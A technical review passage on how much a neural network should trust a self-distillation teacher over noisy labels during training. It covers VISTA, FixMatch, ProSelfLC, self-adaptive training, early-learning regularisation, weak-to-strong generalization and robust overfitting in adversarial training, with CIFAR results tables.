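Suppose there are 100 validation images. The best version gets 70 right, the second gets 68 right, including 6 that the best version missed, and a third gets 50 right, including 2 that both others missed. The credits are 70, 6 and 2, so the weights are 0.897, 0.077 and 0.026. The total credit cannot exceed the number of validation images, so the best version's weight is always at least its validation accuracy. Late in training on clean CIFAR-100, where accuracy is near 80%, a single network therefore supplies most of the teacher's prediction. If that network is a recent one, VISTA is more similar to PS-KD than it appears.

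A version that gets no credit can be deleted, because Corn and Weinshall prove that it will never get any later. Also deleting versions with very little credit reduced the maximum number stored from 173 to 7 on clean CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy from 80.25% to 80.08%.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy in per cent was:

| Labels | Ordinary training, stopped early | VISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.66 | 80.25 |
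| 20% wrong at random | 64.98 | 74.09 |
| 40% wrong at random | 59.37 | 69.75 |
| 60% wrong at random | 50.92 | 59.42 |
| 40% wrong, by human annotators | 54.53 | 63.92 |

The gain is between 8 and 11 points when labels are wrong and 1.6 when they are right.

Corn and Weinshall also report that VISTA beats PS-KD on clean CIFAR-100, with an error of 19.75% against 20.82% on ResNet-18. However, they copied PS-KD's figure from earlier papers, and the training recipes differ. Their own network trained on labels alone had an error of 21.34%, nearly three points lower than the baseline of Kim and colleagues. PS-KD reduced error by 3.4 points from its own baseline, and VISTA by 1.6 points from its own. These reductions don't show which method is better either, because a weaker baseline leaves more room to improve.

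### VISTA's test of schedules

Corn and Weinshall also varied the schedule while keeping the teacher the same, on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong at random. They tried three constants, a straight line, a cosine, and their exponential curve with 1, 2 or 3 in the exponent. The table adds the weight a quarter of the way through and the average weight over the run, which follow from the formulas:

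| Schedule | λ at 25% | Average λ | Final λ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.39 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 61.68 |
| Constant 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 69.26 |
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 69.36 |
| Exponential, 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 69.23 |
| Exponential, 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 69.75 |
| Exponential, 3 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 69.53 |

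A constant teacher weight of 1 gives chance accuracy on 100 classes, as expected for a network that starts from random weights and learns only from itself. A constant weight of 0.5 raises accuracy about two points above ordinary training, and every rising schedule raises it about ten. Corn and Weinshall conclude that the weight should increase but that the exact curve does not matter.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported. The first half is weaker, because the rising schedules also end at a different weight from the constant 0.5. The final weight matters a great deal when 40% of the labels are wrong. A constant 0.5 leaves half the target on the label, so the teacher can never outweigh a wrong label, however good it becomes. The linear and cosine schedules pass 0.5 halfway through the run, and the default exponential schedule passes it after 28% of the run. From then on, a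 confident teacher can correct wrong labels.

The linear and cosine schedules beat a constant weight of 0.5 by nearly eight points, even though their own weights average exactly 0.5, so the gain does not come simply from using the teacher more. The timing of the teacher's weight matters, but the experiment does not show whether the gain comes from a lower weight at the start or a higher weight at the end. It did not include a schedule that rises from 0 to 0.5 or any constant between 0.5 and 1. A constant of 0.8 or 0.9 would still have given the student some true labels from the start, and might have come close to the rising schedules.

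The exponential schedules suggest that the teacher's late weight matters more than its early weight, at least when many labels are wrong. A quarter of the way through training, the teacher's weight ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across schedules, and accuracy did not fall as this early weight rose. The steepest exponential curve scored 69.53%, with a run-to-run error of 0.59 points, and the cosine scored 69.36%. If an inaccurate early teacher did serious harm at moderate weights, the steepest curve should have scored lower.

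The choice of teacher probably matters more than the shape of the schedule. With 40% of labels wrong in a systematic pattern, Corn and Weinshall replaced the credits with weights based only on each version's validation accuracy. The score fell from 67.17% to 62.37%, a drop about nine times as large as the spread between the rising schedules.

None of these tests includes a schedule that starts at 0.7, as ADR's does, and all of them use unattacked images. ADR's ablation compares annealing with constant values in adversarial training.

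### Returning to the labels

Kang and Kim's results suggest that increasing trust in the teacher later in training is not always better. Their teacher is the network's confusion matrix, in which each row gives the share of a true class's images that the network assigned to each class. A running average over epochs, with a decay of 0.9, smooths the matrix, and each row serves as the soft target for all images of that class.

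A ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 labels alone reached 75.61% accuracy. Training on labels for 30 epochs and then on a mixture with 85% of the weight on the table gave 66.34%. Switching after 60 epochs gave 73.47%, still below labels alone. Alternating between labels and the mixture at the same weight gave 75.64%, about the same as labels alone, and lowering the table's weight to 70% raised accuracy to 76.44%. The best 200-epoch run alternated in blocks of 30 epochs, finished with 80 epochs on labels alone, and reached 76.96%.

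Kang and Kim attribute the failure of the single switch to confirmation bias. Some confusions in the table are meaningless, such as bird with car, and a long phase of training on them makes them stronger. Going back to the labels corrects them. Any teacher built from the student carries this risk, but this one is an extreme case because it gives every photograph of a cat the same target, even one that looks like a dog. It therefore lacks most of what makes a later teacher worth trusting. The early switch and the high weight both hurt, and the experiment does not fully separate their effects. These are also tuning runs, so the best result would probably be a little worse on a fresh test.

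### Confidence instead of a clock

All these schedules depend only on how far training has got, so at any moment they treat every image alike, apart from ADR's correction. *SoftMatch* (2023) shows that a linear ramp-up in semi-supervised learning does not change the share of correct predictions among those the student learns from, because the weight is the same for every unlabelled image and cancels out of the calculation. Schedules based only on training progress can therefore limit how much the student learns from a bad teacher, but they cannot pick out the teacher's good predictions.

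The alternative is to use the teacher only where it is confident. The best-known example is *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), a method for training with few labels. The network classifies a slightly shifted or flipped version of an unlabelled image. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes a hard label, and the network is trained to predict it from a heavily distorted version of the same image. Otherwise, the image contributes nothing to the loss.

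Sohn and colleagues found that they did not need to ramp up the weight on unlabelled images. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training and more pass as the network grows confident, which they describe as a curriculum that comes "for free". *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) attributes this to FixMatch dividing the unlabelled loss by the number of all unlabelled images in the batch, not by the number that pass. If a tenth pass, the unlabelled loss has about a tenth of the weight it would have if all did. The threshold therefore raises the weight during training, at a pace that depends on the network.

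On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, FixMatch had an error of 5.07% and Mean Teacher 32.32% in the same codebase. FixMatch also uses much stronger distortions, so this gap doesn't show that thresholds work better than ramp-ups. In an ablation on one set of 250 labels, a threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error, 4.84%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 increased the error only slightly, while a low threshold increased it by more than 1.5 points. Sohn and colleagues conclude that a few accurate targets are better than many doubtful ones. The threshold was not enough on its own, because when they replaced the heavy distortion with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance.

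A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness to an early start. It can exclude the teacher for too long:

- *Transferable Candidate Proposal with Bounded Uncertainty* (2023) notes that FixMatch can learn slowly at the beginning, when few predictions reach 0.95. It describes a successor, FreeMatch, which adjusts one overall threshold and one for each class at every step, based on the network's current confidence.
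- *Dash* (2021) argues that any fixed threshold will at some stage drop too many correct predictions or keep too many wrong ones, and moves the threshold during training instead. *Self Adaptive Threshold Pseudo-labeling and Unreliable Sample Contrastive Loss* (2024) objects that the pace of this movement is itself an arbitrary setting.
- *μMatch* (2026) compared six fixed and changing thresholds on electron-microscope images. On one dataset the threshold had to be low early in training, or it would have excluded the uncertain predictions entirely and left nothing to learn from the unlabelled images.

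These methods also depend on training time, but in the opposite direction from PS-KD. Early in training, they lower the confidence threshold for the teacher's predictions, whereas PS-KD lowers the teacher's weight. The two approaches are less opposed than they seem, because confidence is also low early in training, and a lower threshold may only raise the number of usable predictions to a useful level.

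#### A test of both together

The nearest thing to a head-to-head comparison comes from Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *ProSelfLC*, who trained on labels that may be wrong. Their teacher is the current student. They set the weight separately for each image by multiplying a clock by a confidence:

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−B × (u − 0.5))) × confidence

The first factor follows an S-shaped curve that reaches one half midway through training. With B = 8, the lowest value tried, it rises from 0.02 at the start to 0.12 after a quarter of training, 0.88 after three quarters and 0.98 at the end. The confidence is either the probability of the top class or one minus the prediction's entropy, with the entropy scaled so that a uniform prediction has a confidence of zero.

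Late in training, this rule does the opposite of ADR's. Suppose an image is labelled truck, but the network assigns probabilities of 0.95 to cat, 0.01 to dog and 0.04 to truck, and λ is 0.8. In *ProSelfLC* the target becomes 0.76 for cat, 0.008 for dog and 0.232 for truck, so cat outweighs the labelled class. ADR would train on the label alone, because the gap of 0.91 between the probabilities for cat and truck exceeds λ. ADR assumes that the label is correct, while Wang and colleagues assume that a confident network is more reliable than the label late in training. Which rule is better depends on how many labels are wrong.

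They compared the two confidence measures with a constant of 1, which leaves only the time schedule. Both measures worked better than the constant, which is direct evidence that choosing among predictions improves on a time schedule alone. The comparison did not include confidence without the time schedule, so it cannot show whether the schedule is still needed when confidence is used.

Their other comparison is with a fixed λ, on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and labels wrong at random. Accuracy at the end of training was:

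| Wrong labels | Labels only | Fixed λ | Clock × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| 20% | 61.9 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.6 | 61.1 | 68.4 |
| 60% | 32.2 | 45.4 | 58.8 |

The schedule's advantage over a fixed λ grows from 1.1 points with clean labels to 13.4 points when 60% of the labels are wrong. But the listed values for the fixed λ stop at 0.5, the same limit as in VISTA's test, so here too the teacher could never outweigh a wrong label in the fixed version.

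## What happens when the teacher or the label is wrong

Raising the teacher's weight λ during training makes sense if the teacher makes fewer mistakes as it learns. Some mistakes do disappear, but others last for the whole run, and the teacher often gets worse towards the end when the dataset contains wrong labels.

### How the teacher's mistakes reach the student

At the start of training, the teacher's output is nearly uniform. Suppose that teacher and student both give a cat photograph a probability of one third for each of cat, dog and truck. With the label alone, the gradient on the cat logit is −0.67. With a teacher weight of λ = 0.7, the target for cat is 0.53 and the gradient is −0.2. Training still raises the cat logit and lowers the other two, but at 30% of the speed. Starting with a low λ avoids most of this delay.

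A systematic mistake by the teacher does more damage. Suppose the teacher takes every Siamese cat for a dog, with probabilities of 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Cat remains the most probable class in the target only while λ is below about 0.77, and above that the student learns the mistake. This kind of error does not fade with training, so a rising λ makes it worse. ADR's correction rule keeps the labelled class the most probable in such cases, provided the label is right.

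A wrong label can also make the teacher wrong late in training. Suppose a cat photograph is labelled "truck". Halfway through the run, the teacher may still give 0.8 to cat, 0.15 to dog and 0.05 to truck. At λ = 0.8 the target is then 0.64 for cat and 0.24 for truck, so the student learns the right class despite the label. But the target still gives truck too much weight, and a large network can eventually memorise the label. The teacher then follows the student and predicts truck too. After that, no value of λ helps, so a rising λ protects the student only if it gets high before memorisation sets in.

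A trust schedule uses training time as a proxy for the teacher's accuracy. With clean labels this is reasonable, because accuracy mostly rises until the end. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained with 40% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of the averaged weights peaked at epoch 100 and then fell by almost ten points. A schedule that keeps rising after such a peak gives the teacher more weight as its accuracy falls. Accuracy is also an average over images, and the teacher may be right about one image from the fifth epoch and wrong about another throughout training. VISTA checks its teachers on held-out images instead of relying on training time alone, though this requires setting aside some labelled data.

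### Confirmation bias

An EMA teacher is built entirely from the student's weights, so it inherits the student's mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to wrong labels predicted by the network itself. Training on such a label makes the network more confident in its mistake and harder to correct.

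An EMA teacher averages the student's weights over many training steps, so a mistake that the student makes at only one step has little effect on the targets. At γ = 0.995, the weights from any one step make up at most 0.5% of the teacher. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the student makes at every step, because every version in the average shares it.

The loop can also keep a mistake alive for longer than the teacher's memory. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" too much probability on some cat photographs, by an amount m, and the student matches its target closely. A correct label adds no error, so the student's error is λ × m. If averaging the weights also roughly averages the predictions, the next update changes the teacher's error to

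m ← γ × m + (1 − γ) × λ × m

Each step removes a share (1 − γ)(1 − λ) of the error. It therefore shrinks to 37% of its original size in

1 / ((1 − γ)(1 − λ)) steps

This is the teacher's memory divided by the label's weight. In epochs of 391 steps, it comes to:

| γ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.5 epochs | 1.7 epochs | 10 epochs |
| 0.999 | 2.6 epochs | 8.5 epochs | 51 epochs |

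A real student takes time to match its target, so the true figures are probably higher. For an image with no label, λ is effectively 1, and the error persists unless the network learns to correct it from other images.

Arazo and colleagues measured the bias in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images. For the remaining images it learned from its own predictions, which they refreshed after every epoch, and its error was 11.40%. Adding mixup, which blends pairs of images and their targets, reduced the error to 7.16%, because blended targets make the network less sure of its guesses. With only 500 labels, the error was 32.10% even with mixup. A batch of 100 images then contains one labelled image on average, so almost all of the gradient comes from the network's own guesses. They therefore put a minimum number of labelled images in every batch, which has much the same purpose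 as keeping λ below 1 in a mixed target.

Early mistakes may matter most when labels are few. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong predictions happens at the beginning of training, and finds that better targets then improve the final model. In VISTA's test of schedules, a fairly high early λ did no visible harm, but every image had a label, even if many of the labels were wrong.

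The same loop between teacher and student can also spread improvements. When Tarvainen and Valpola cut the link from teacher to student, the student learned more slowly and began to overfit sooner.

### When a poor teacher still helps

Some experiments seem to show that the teacher's accuracy hardly matters. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, stopped the training of several teachers early and used them to teach MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100:

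| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.38 |
| ResNet-18 after 1 epoch | 15.48 | 70.65 |
| ResNet-18, finished | 75.87 | 71.05 |
| ResNet-50 after 50 epochs | 45.82 | 71.45 |
| ResNet-50, finished | 78.16 | 71.04 |
| ResNeXt-29 after 50 epochs | 51.94 | 71.52 |
| ResNeXt-29, finished | 81.03 | 71.65 |

A teacher that misclassified 85% of the test images gave most of the benefit of a fully trained one. On Tiny ImageNet, the same student gained 1.16 points from a teacher with 9.41% accuracy and 1.64 points from the fully trained teacher.

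Yuan and colleagues explain this as label smoothing, since a high temperature makes even a bad teacher's predictions nearly uniform. To check, they replaced the teacher with a hand-made distribution that put 99% of the probability on the correct class and spread the rest evenly, then flattened it with a high temperature. This distribution contained no information about which classes resemble each other, yet MobileNetV2 reached 70.88% accuracy with it, compared with 69.32% with ordinary label smoothing. They chose the temperature and the teacher's weight by grid search, which may have given the distilled models an advantage over label smoothing.

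The result depends on conditions that self-distillation does not always meet. The labels were clean, and the true label stayed in the loss throughout. The settings suited weak teachers, since the grid search could pick whatever temperature and weight did best. Most importantly, the teachers were frozen, so their mistakes stayed the same throughout training and the student could learn to disagree with them. An EMA teacher would change as the student responded to its mistakes. The experiment supports the claim that an uninformative teacher does little harm early in training, but it is much weaker evidence about a teacher that is confidently wrong and changes with the student.

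*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) compared many frozen teachers for the same student and found that more accurate teachers generally produced better students, though the relationship was not linear and the student's capacity limited the gain.

### Why networks learn the right labels first

A teacher can correct a wrong label only if the network learns the true pattern before it memorises the exceptions, as it usually does. Suppose a training set contains 100 similar photographs of cats, 60 labelled "cat" and 40 labelled "dog". As long as the network cannot tell them apart, it gives them all the same probability p of being a cat. The 60 right labels push p up with a total gradient of 60 × (1 − p), and the 40 wrong labels push it down with 40 × p. The two balance at p = 0.6, so the network classifies all 100 photographs correctly, although it agrees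 with only 60 of the labels. To reduce the loss further, it has to pick out the 40 mislabelled photographs by their individual details, which takes longer.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that even a linear classifier learns the true classes before it memorises wrong labels. Their data come from two normally distributed clusters, with nearly as many input dimensions as examples. If the clusters are tight enough, accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true classes, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99% early in training. Later the classifier memorises every wrong label. At first all examples have gradients of similar size, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction of training. As the classifier improves, the gradients from those examples shrink and the gradients from the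 mislabelled ones grow until they dominate.

Liu and colleagues saw the same two phases in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. About 36% of the labels were wrong, because a randomised label can be right by chance. Even when 80% of the labels are randomised, the correct label is still the most common one in each class, at 28% compared with 8% for each of the others.

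The argument fails if the wrong labels follow a pattern. If annotators label every blurred cat a dog, the network can learn that simple rule early, and the teacher will repeat it.

### Self-adaptive training

Huang and colleagues designed self-adaptive training to use the period before memorisation. The method stores a target for every training image and proceeds as follows:

1. Set each target equal to the image's label.
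2. Train on these targets for 60 epochs without changing them.
3. From then on, update each target once per epoch to 0.9 × the old target + 0.1 × the network's current prediction.
4. Multiply each image's loss by the largest probability in its target, so that images with uncertain targets count for less.

The trust weight λ stays at zero for 60 epochs and then climbs rapidly towards 1 as the target is updated once per epoch. After n updates, the label's share of the target is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one half after 7 updates, to 12% after 20 and below 1% after 44. If the network confidently predicts "cat" for a picture labelled "truck", cat overtakes truck in the target after 7 updates. The image then has only about half its normal weight in the loss, and it regains the rest as the target approaches 100% cat.

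Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs with randomised labels. Test accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% random | CIFAR-10, 80% random | CIFAR-100, 40% random | CIFAR-100, 80% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, stopped early | 81.82 | 60.99 | 48.60 | 17.28 |
| Self-adaptive training | 92.64 | 78.58 | 71.38 | 38.72 |
| Without the image weights | 92.49 | 78.10 | 69.52 | 36.78 |
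| Without the moving average | 72.00 | 28.17 | 50.93 | 11.57 |

On CIFAR-10, self-adaptive training beat early stopping by 11 points with 40% random labels and by 18 points with 80%. At the end of the 40% run, 94.6% of the stored targets gave the true class the highest probability. Early stopping also avoids memorisation, but it prevents the model from learning more from the correctly labelled images.

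Most of the gain depends on the moving average. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.00% and 28.17%, far below early stopping. Label smoothing gave almost the same results, 71.59% and 28.19%, so softer targets alone do not protect against wrong labels. The moving average smooths the predictions over about ten epochs and also lets the label fade from the target. The ablation removes both effects at once, so it cannot show which matters more.

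The starting epoch matters as well. Huang and colleagues chose 60 because overfitting began around then in ordinary training. With 40% random labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.64% when starting at epoch 60, 89.58% at epoch 20 and 88.83% at epoch 100. Starting 40 epochs too early or too late therefore lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Both results were still far better than early stopping, so the timing does not have to be exact. But the best epoch depends on when memorisation starts, which may change with the learning rate, the network or the share of wrong labels.

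A broad range of decay values for the stored targets also worked. Accuracy was 90.17% with a decay of 0.6 and 92.54% with 0.95. Accuracy dropped to 84.38% with 0.99, probably because the label then fades too slowly. At that decay, the label would still make up more than half of the target for the first 68 epochs of updates and a quarter at the end of the run.

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. Self-adaptive training did worse than ordinary training only when the network was about ten times smaller than the standard version. Such a network underfits the data, and its predictions are too ambiguous to improve on the labels. It also has less capacity to memorise wrong labels, so guarding against memorisation helps less.

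Storing a target for every image takes more memory than an EMA teacher. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, the targets need about 4.5 GB, while a second copy of a ResNet-50 needs about 100 MB.

Huang and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression with a suitable learning rate, the gap between the predictions and the stored targets shrinks to zero. Training therefore converges, but the targets may still be wrong, because the gap is also zero when the network fully fits targets that contain its own mistakes.

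### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues found that mixing the label with a running average of past predictions delays memorisation but does not prevent it. They added a second loss to the usual cross-entropy, which pulled the student towards the averaged predictions with strength c. The gradient on the logits is then

(p − label) + c × (p − t)

This gradient equals 1 + c times the gradient for a mixed target with λ = c/(1 + c), so the test was of the ordinary mixture with a constant λ. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, a low strength did little. A higher strength made the network first overfit its early predictions, right or wrong, and eventually memorise the wrong labels. This is probably because, when t follows p closely, the gradient is roughly (1 − λ)(p − label), which is weaker than before but still pushes p towards the wrong label.

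Their alternative rewards agreement between student and teacher directly:

loss = cross-entropy with the label + ρ × log(1 − Σₖ p(k) × t(k))

They write the strength ρ as λ, but it is a multiplier and not a share of the target. The sum inside the logarithm is close to 1 when student and teacher are both confident in the same class, and the added term is then strongly negative. Its gradient on the logit of class k is

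ρ × p(k) × (Σⱼ p(j) × t(j) − t(k)) / (1 − Σⱼ p(j) × t(j))

For the class that the teacher ranks first, the gradient of the added term with respect to the logit is negative or zero, so the term never lowers that logit. A mixed target does lower it once the student assigns that class a higher probability than the target does.

The difference is easiest to see when the teacher is completely sure of the true class. The added gradient on that class's logit is then simply −ρ × p. For a student that gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the total gradients are:

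| Training target | Image with the right label | Image with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Mixed with the teacher, λ = 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Early-learning regularisation, ρ = 1 | −1.0 | 0 |

A negative gradient raises the true class's logit. With labels only, the mislabelled image has nine times as much influence as the correctly labelled one, and it lowers that logit. Mixing reduces the mislabelled image's influence but leaves it stronger than the correctly labelled image's. Early-learning regularisation cancels the wrong label's effect and keeps the correctly labelled image influential, even though the student has already learned it.

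The method cancels correct labels just as readily. If the teacher confidently classifies a cat as a dog and the student agrees, the correct label "cat" does not move the student toward the right answer. Liu and colleagues rely on the teacher forming its predictions before memorisation begins, when they are mostly right. For CIFAR-100 they raise ρ gradually, which gives the teacher time to learn first.

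On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 trained this way reached 89.15% accuracy with 40% random labels and 73.86% with 80%. Ordinary training reached 81.88% and 53.82%, and mixing the label with the network's current predictions improved on those results by less than half a percentage point. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, the method reached 91.43% and 80.69%, about the same as self-adaptive training.

Liu and colleagues' method uses averaged predictions. Taking those predictions from a network with averaged weights, as an EMA teacher does, raised accuracy from 90.83% to 92.09% with 40% random labels and from 72.54% to 76.50% with 80%. An EMA teacher is therefore useful when some labels are wrong, but the loss function still has to stop the student from memorising those labels. When Liu and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network trained on labels alone, the averages eventually overfitted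 the wrong labels too.

### Weak supervisors

Labels can also come from a model less capable than the student. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model from the GPT-4 family on the correct answers to half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and then trained a larger model on those labels.

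They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on true labels was recovered by a student trained on the teacher's labels. In an image experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an early neural network with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The student, a classifier built on the features of a much better network, reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with the true labels. It recovered (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%, of the gap. On 22 language tasks, students usually recovered more than 20%, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

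When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, it overfitted well before finishing one pass through the data, and its accuracy on the preference task rose and then fell. It was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes in general rather than memorising individual examples, since it had seen each one at most once. So when wrong labels follow a pattern, even a single epoch can be too long.

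#### The confidence loss

To counter this, Burns and colleagues added the student's own opinion to the target:

target = (1 − λ) × weak label + λ × student's hardened guess

Here the weak label replaces the human label, and the student's guess replaces the teacher's prediction. Burns and colleagues write the weight as α. The tasks have two possible answers, and a "hardened" guess counts as a definite yes or no. The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes, which prevents the student from drifting towards the same answer for everything. This adjustment works only for tasks with few classes and a known balance between them.

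The weight λ on the student's own guess rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training and then stays constant, at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the weak label can never override the student's guess when the two disagree. For the largest students this happens two thirds of the way through the warm-up, after about 13% of training. They have to learn the task from the weak labels before then, because later training mostly reinforces their existing predictions.

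With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with this loss agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. Stopping training at the best point, which requires the true answers to identify, would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap without the confidence loss but only about 5 more with it.

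The loss did slightly worse than plain training when the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor. It also helped little or did harm on tasks where larger models perform worse even with correct labels. In both cases the student has less correct knowledge to rely on.

Other remedies helped less. Burns and colleagues found that averaging the student's weights with an EMA did not help. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when those labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

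#### When the student copies the supervisor's errors

Whether a student surpasses its supervisor depends on how easily it can predict the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues compared kinds of error at the same overall accuracy. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student gained little. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question. Plain training then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap and the confidence loss 4.6%, compared with around 20% and 80% on the original tasks.

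If the student adopts an error during the warm-up, the confidence loss amplifies it. The hardened guess then assigns full probability to the wrong class, and the student trains to become more certain of it. With λ at 0.75, this guess would outweigh the supervisor's label even if the supervisor later gave the right answer with complete confidence. The same confirmation bias occurs with an EMA teacher, but here the guess comes from the current student and nothing smooths it.

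Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to predict which errors a student will copy. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews earlier theory, in which a strong model trained by a weak one improves on it when the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes, and the gain grows with the mismatch between the two. In *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. For one class of students, the paper proves that weighting several supervisors by their own errors alone can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. By the same reasoning, a student could inherit any error its EMA teacher makes, because the two share an architecture and the student can therefore represent all of the teacher's errors.

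However, a student may not need greater capacity to improve on its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for such improvement as greater capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping. It then studies linear regression in which the teacher and student have the same capacity and the student trains to convergence. The number of fresh examples the teacher labels is an important factor in that setting. Equal capacity makes the setting closer to self-distillation, though an EMA teacher normally labels the same images the student has already trained on.

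*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the confidence loss on the much smaller GPT-2 models and found only a slight improvement. It kept the weight λ at 0.2 because the batches were small and a higher value made training less stable. At 0.2 the weak label still makes up most of the target, so the student can do little to correct the label's errors or entrench its own. Swapping the prediction and target in the cross-entropy consistently helped more.

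The risk is probably greatest when the data change. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confident wrong labels can completely destabilise a student when its training data differ from its supervisor's. It cites 2021 work for this, so the warning is not new evidence about the confidence loss. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers a supervisor that has learned a shortcut, such as a link between the answer and a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This can work if the student is more often right where it is confident, but a student that has learned the same shortcut may be most confident on the examples where the shortcut applies.

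## Results in adversarial training

The label may also fit badly in adversarial training, where it describes the original photograph rather than the altered copy the network sees. All of ADR's experiments use adversarial training.

If each image x has a target q, the aim of adversarial training is to find the weights that minimise

the sum over all images of max loss(x′, q)

where the maximum runs over every copy x′ whose pixel values lie within ε of the original's. The number ε is the attack budget. Wu and colleagues set it to 8/255, or about 3% of a pixel's range. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the attacker can shift 3,072 numbers by up to that amount, usually without a person noticing. Nobody can compute the exact maximum, so training approximates it with a short attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which in ADR takes ten steps.

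Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack, so it depends on how strong the attack is. Wu and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two of the attacks follow the gradients of different losses, and another searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs in response to random changes.

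### Robust overfitting

Long training rarely reduces an ordinary image classifier's test accuracy by much, but it does reduce the robustness of adversarially trained networks, a problem called robust overfitting. When Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, its robust accuracy fell from 48.81% at the best checkpoint to 43.19% after 200 epochs, while its clean accuracy, on unaltered images, rose from 82.52% to 83.77%.

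Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that robust accuracy typically peaks between epochs 100 and 120, just after the first cut in the learning rate. Between this peak and the end of training, their ResNet-18s gained robustness on 3.3% of test images and lost it on about 10.2%. Late training had left many of the images that lost robustness too close to a decision boundary, but the final networks still classified more than 95% of them correctly without an attack.

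Hard labels probably contribute to this. Suppose an attack changes a cat photograph so much that a good classifier would give it 0.50 for cat and 0.45 for dog. The hard label still puts 1 on cat, so the gradient on the cat logit is −0.5, and it shrinks only as the network's probability for cat approaches 1. For many images, the network may be able to reach that probability only by memorising them.

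Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated every network at its peak. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. Larger networks failed on fewer images, and a WRN-34-10, a much wider residual network, failed on 1,559. When Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the 5,217 images and trained a new ResNet-18 with hard labels, it eventually fitted nearly all of the wrong labels, and its test robustness rose and fell just as it did with the correct ones. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of images that all the networks could learn did serious damage. So the correct labels of the hardest tenth of the data helped a ResNet-18 little more than random labels did.

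### What robust networks' predictions look like

Wu and colleagues based ADR on a comparison between a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and one trained adversarially. The normal network made confident predictions even on CIFAR-100 photographs, most of which show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, while the robust network spread its probability widely. On CIFAR-10, the robust network usually had low confidence when it was wrong, whereas the normal network's confidence in its wrong predictions ranged evenly from low to high.

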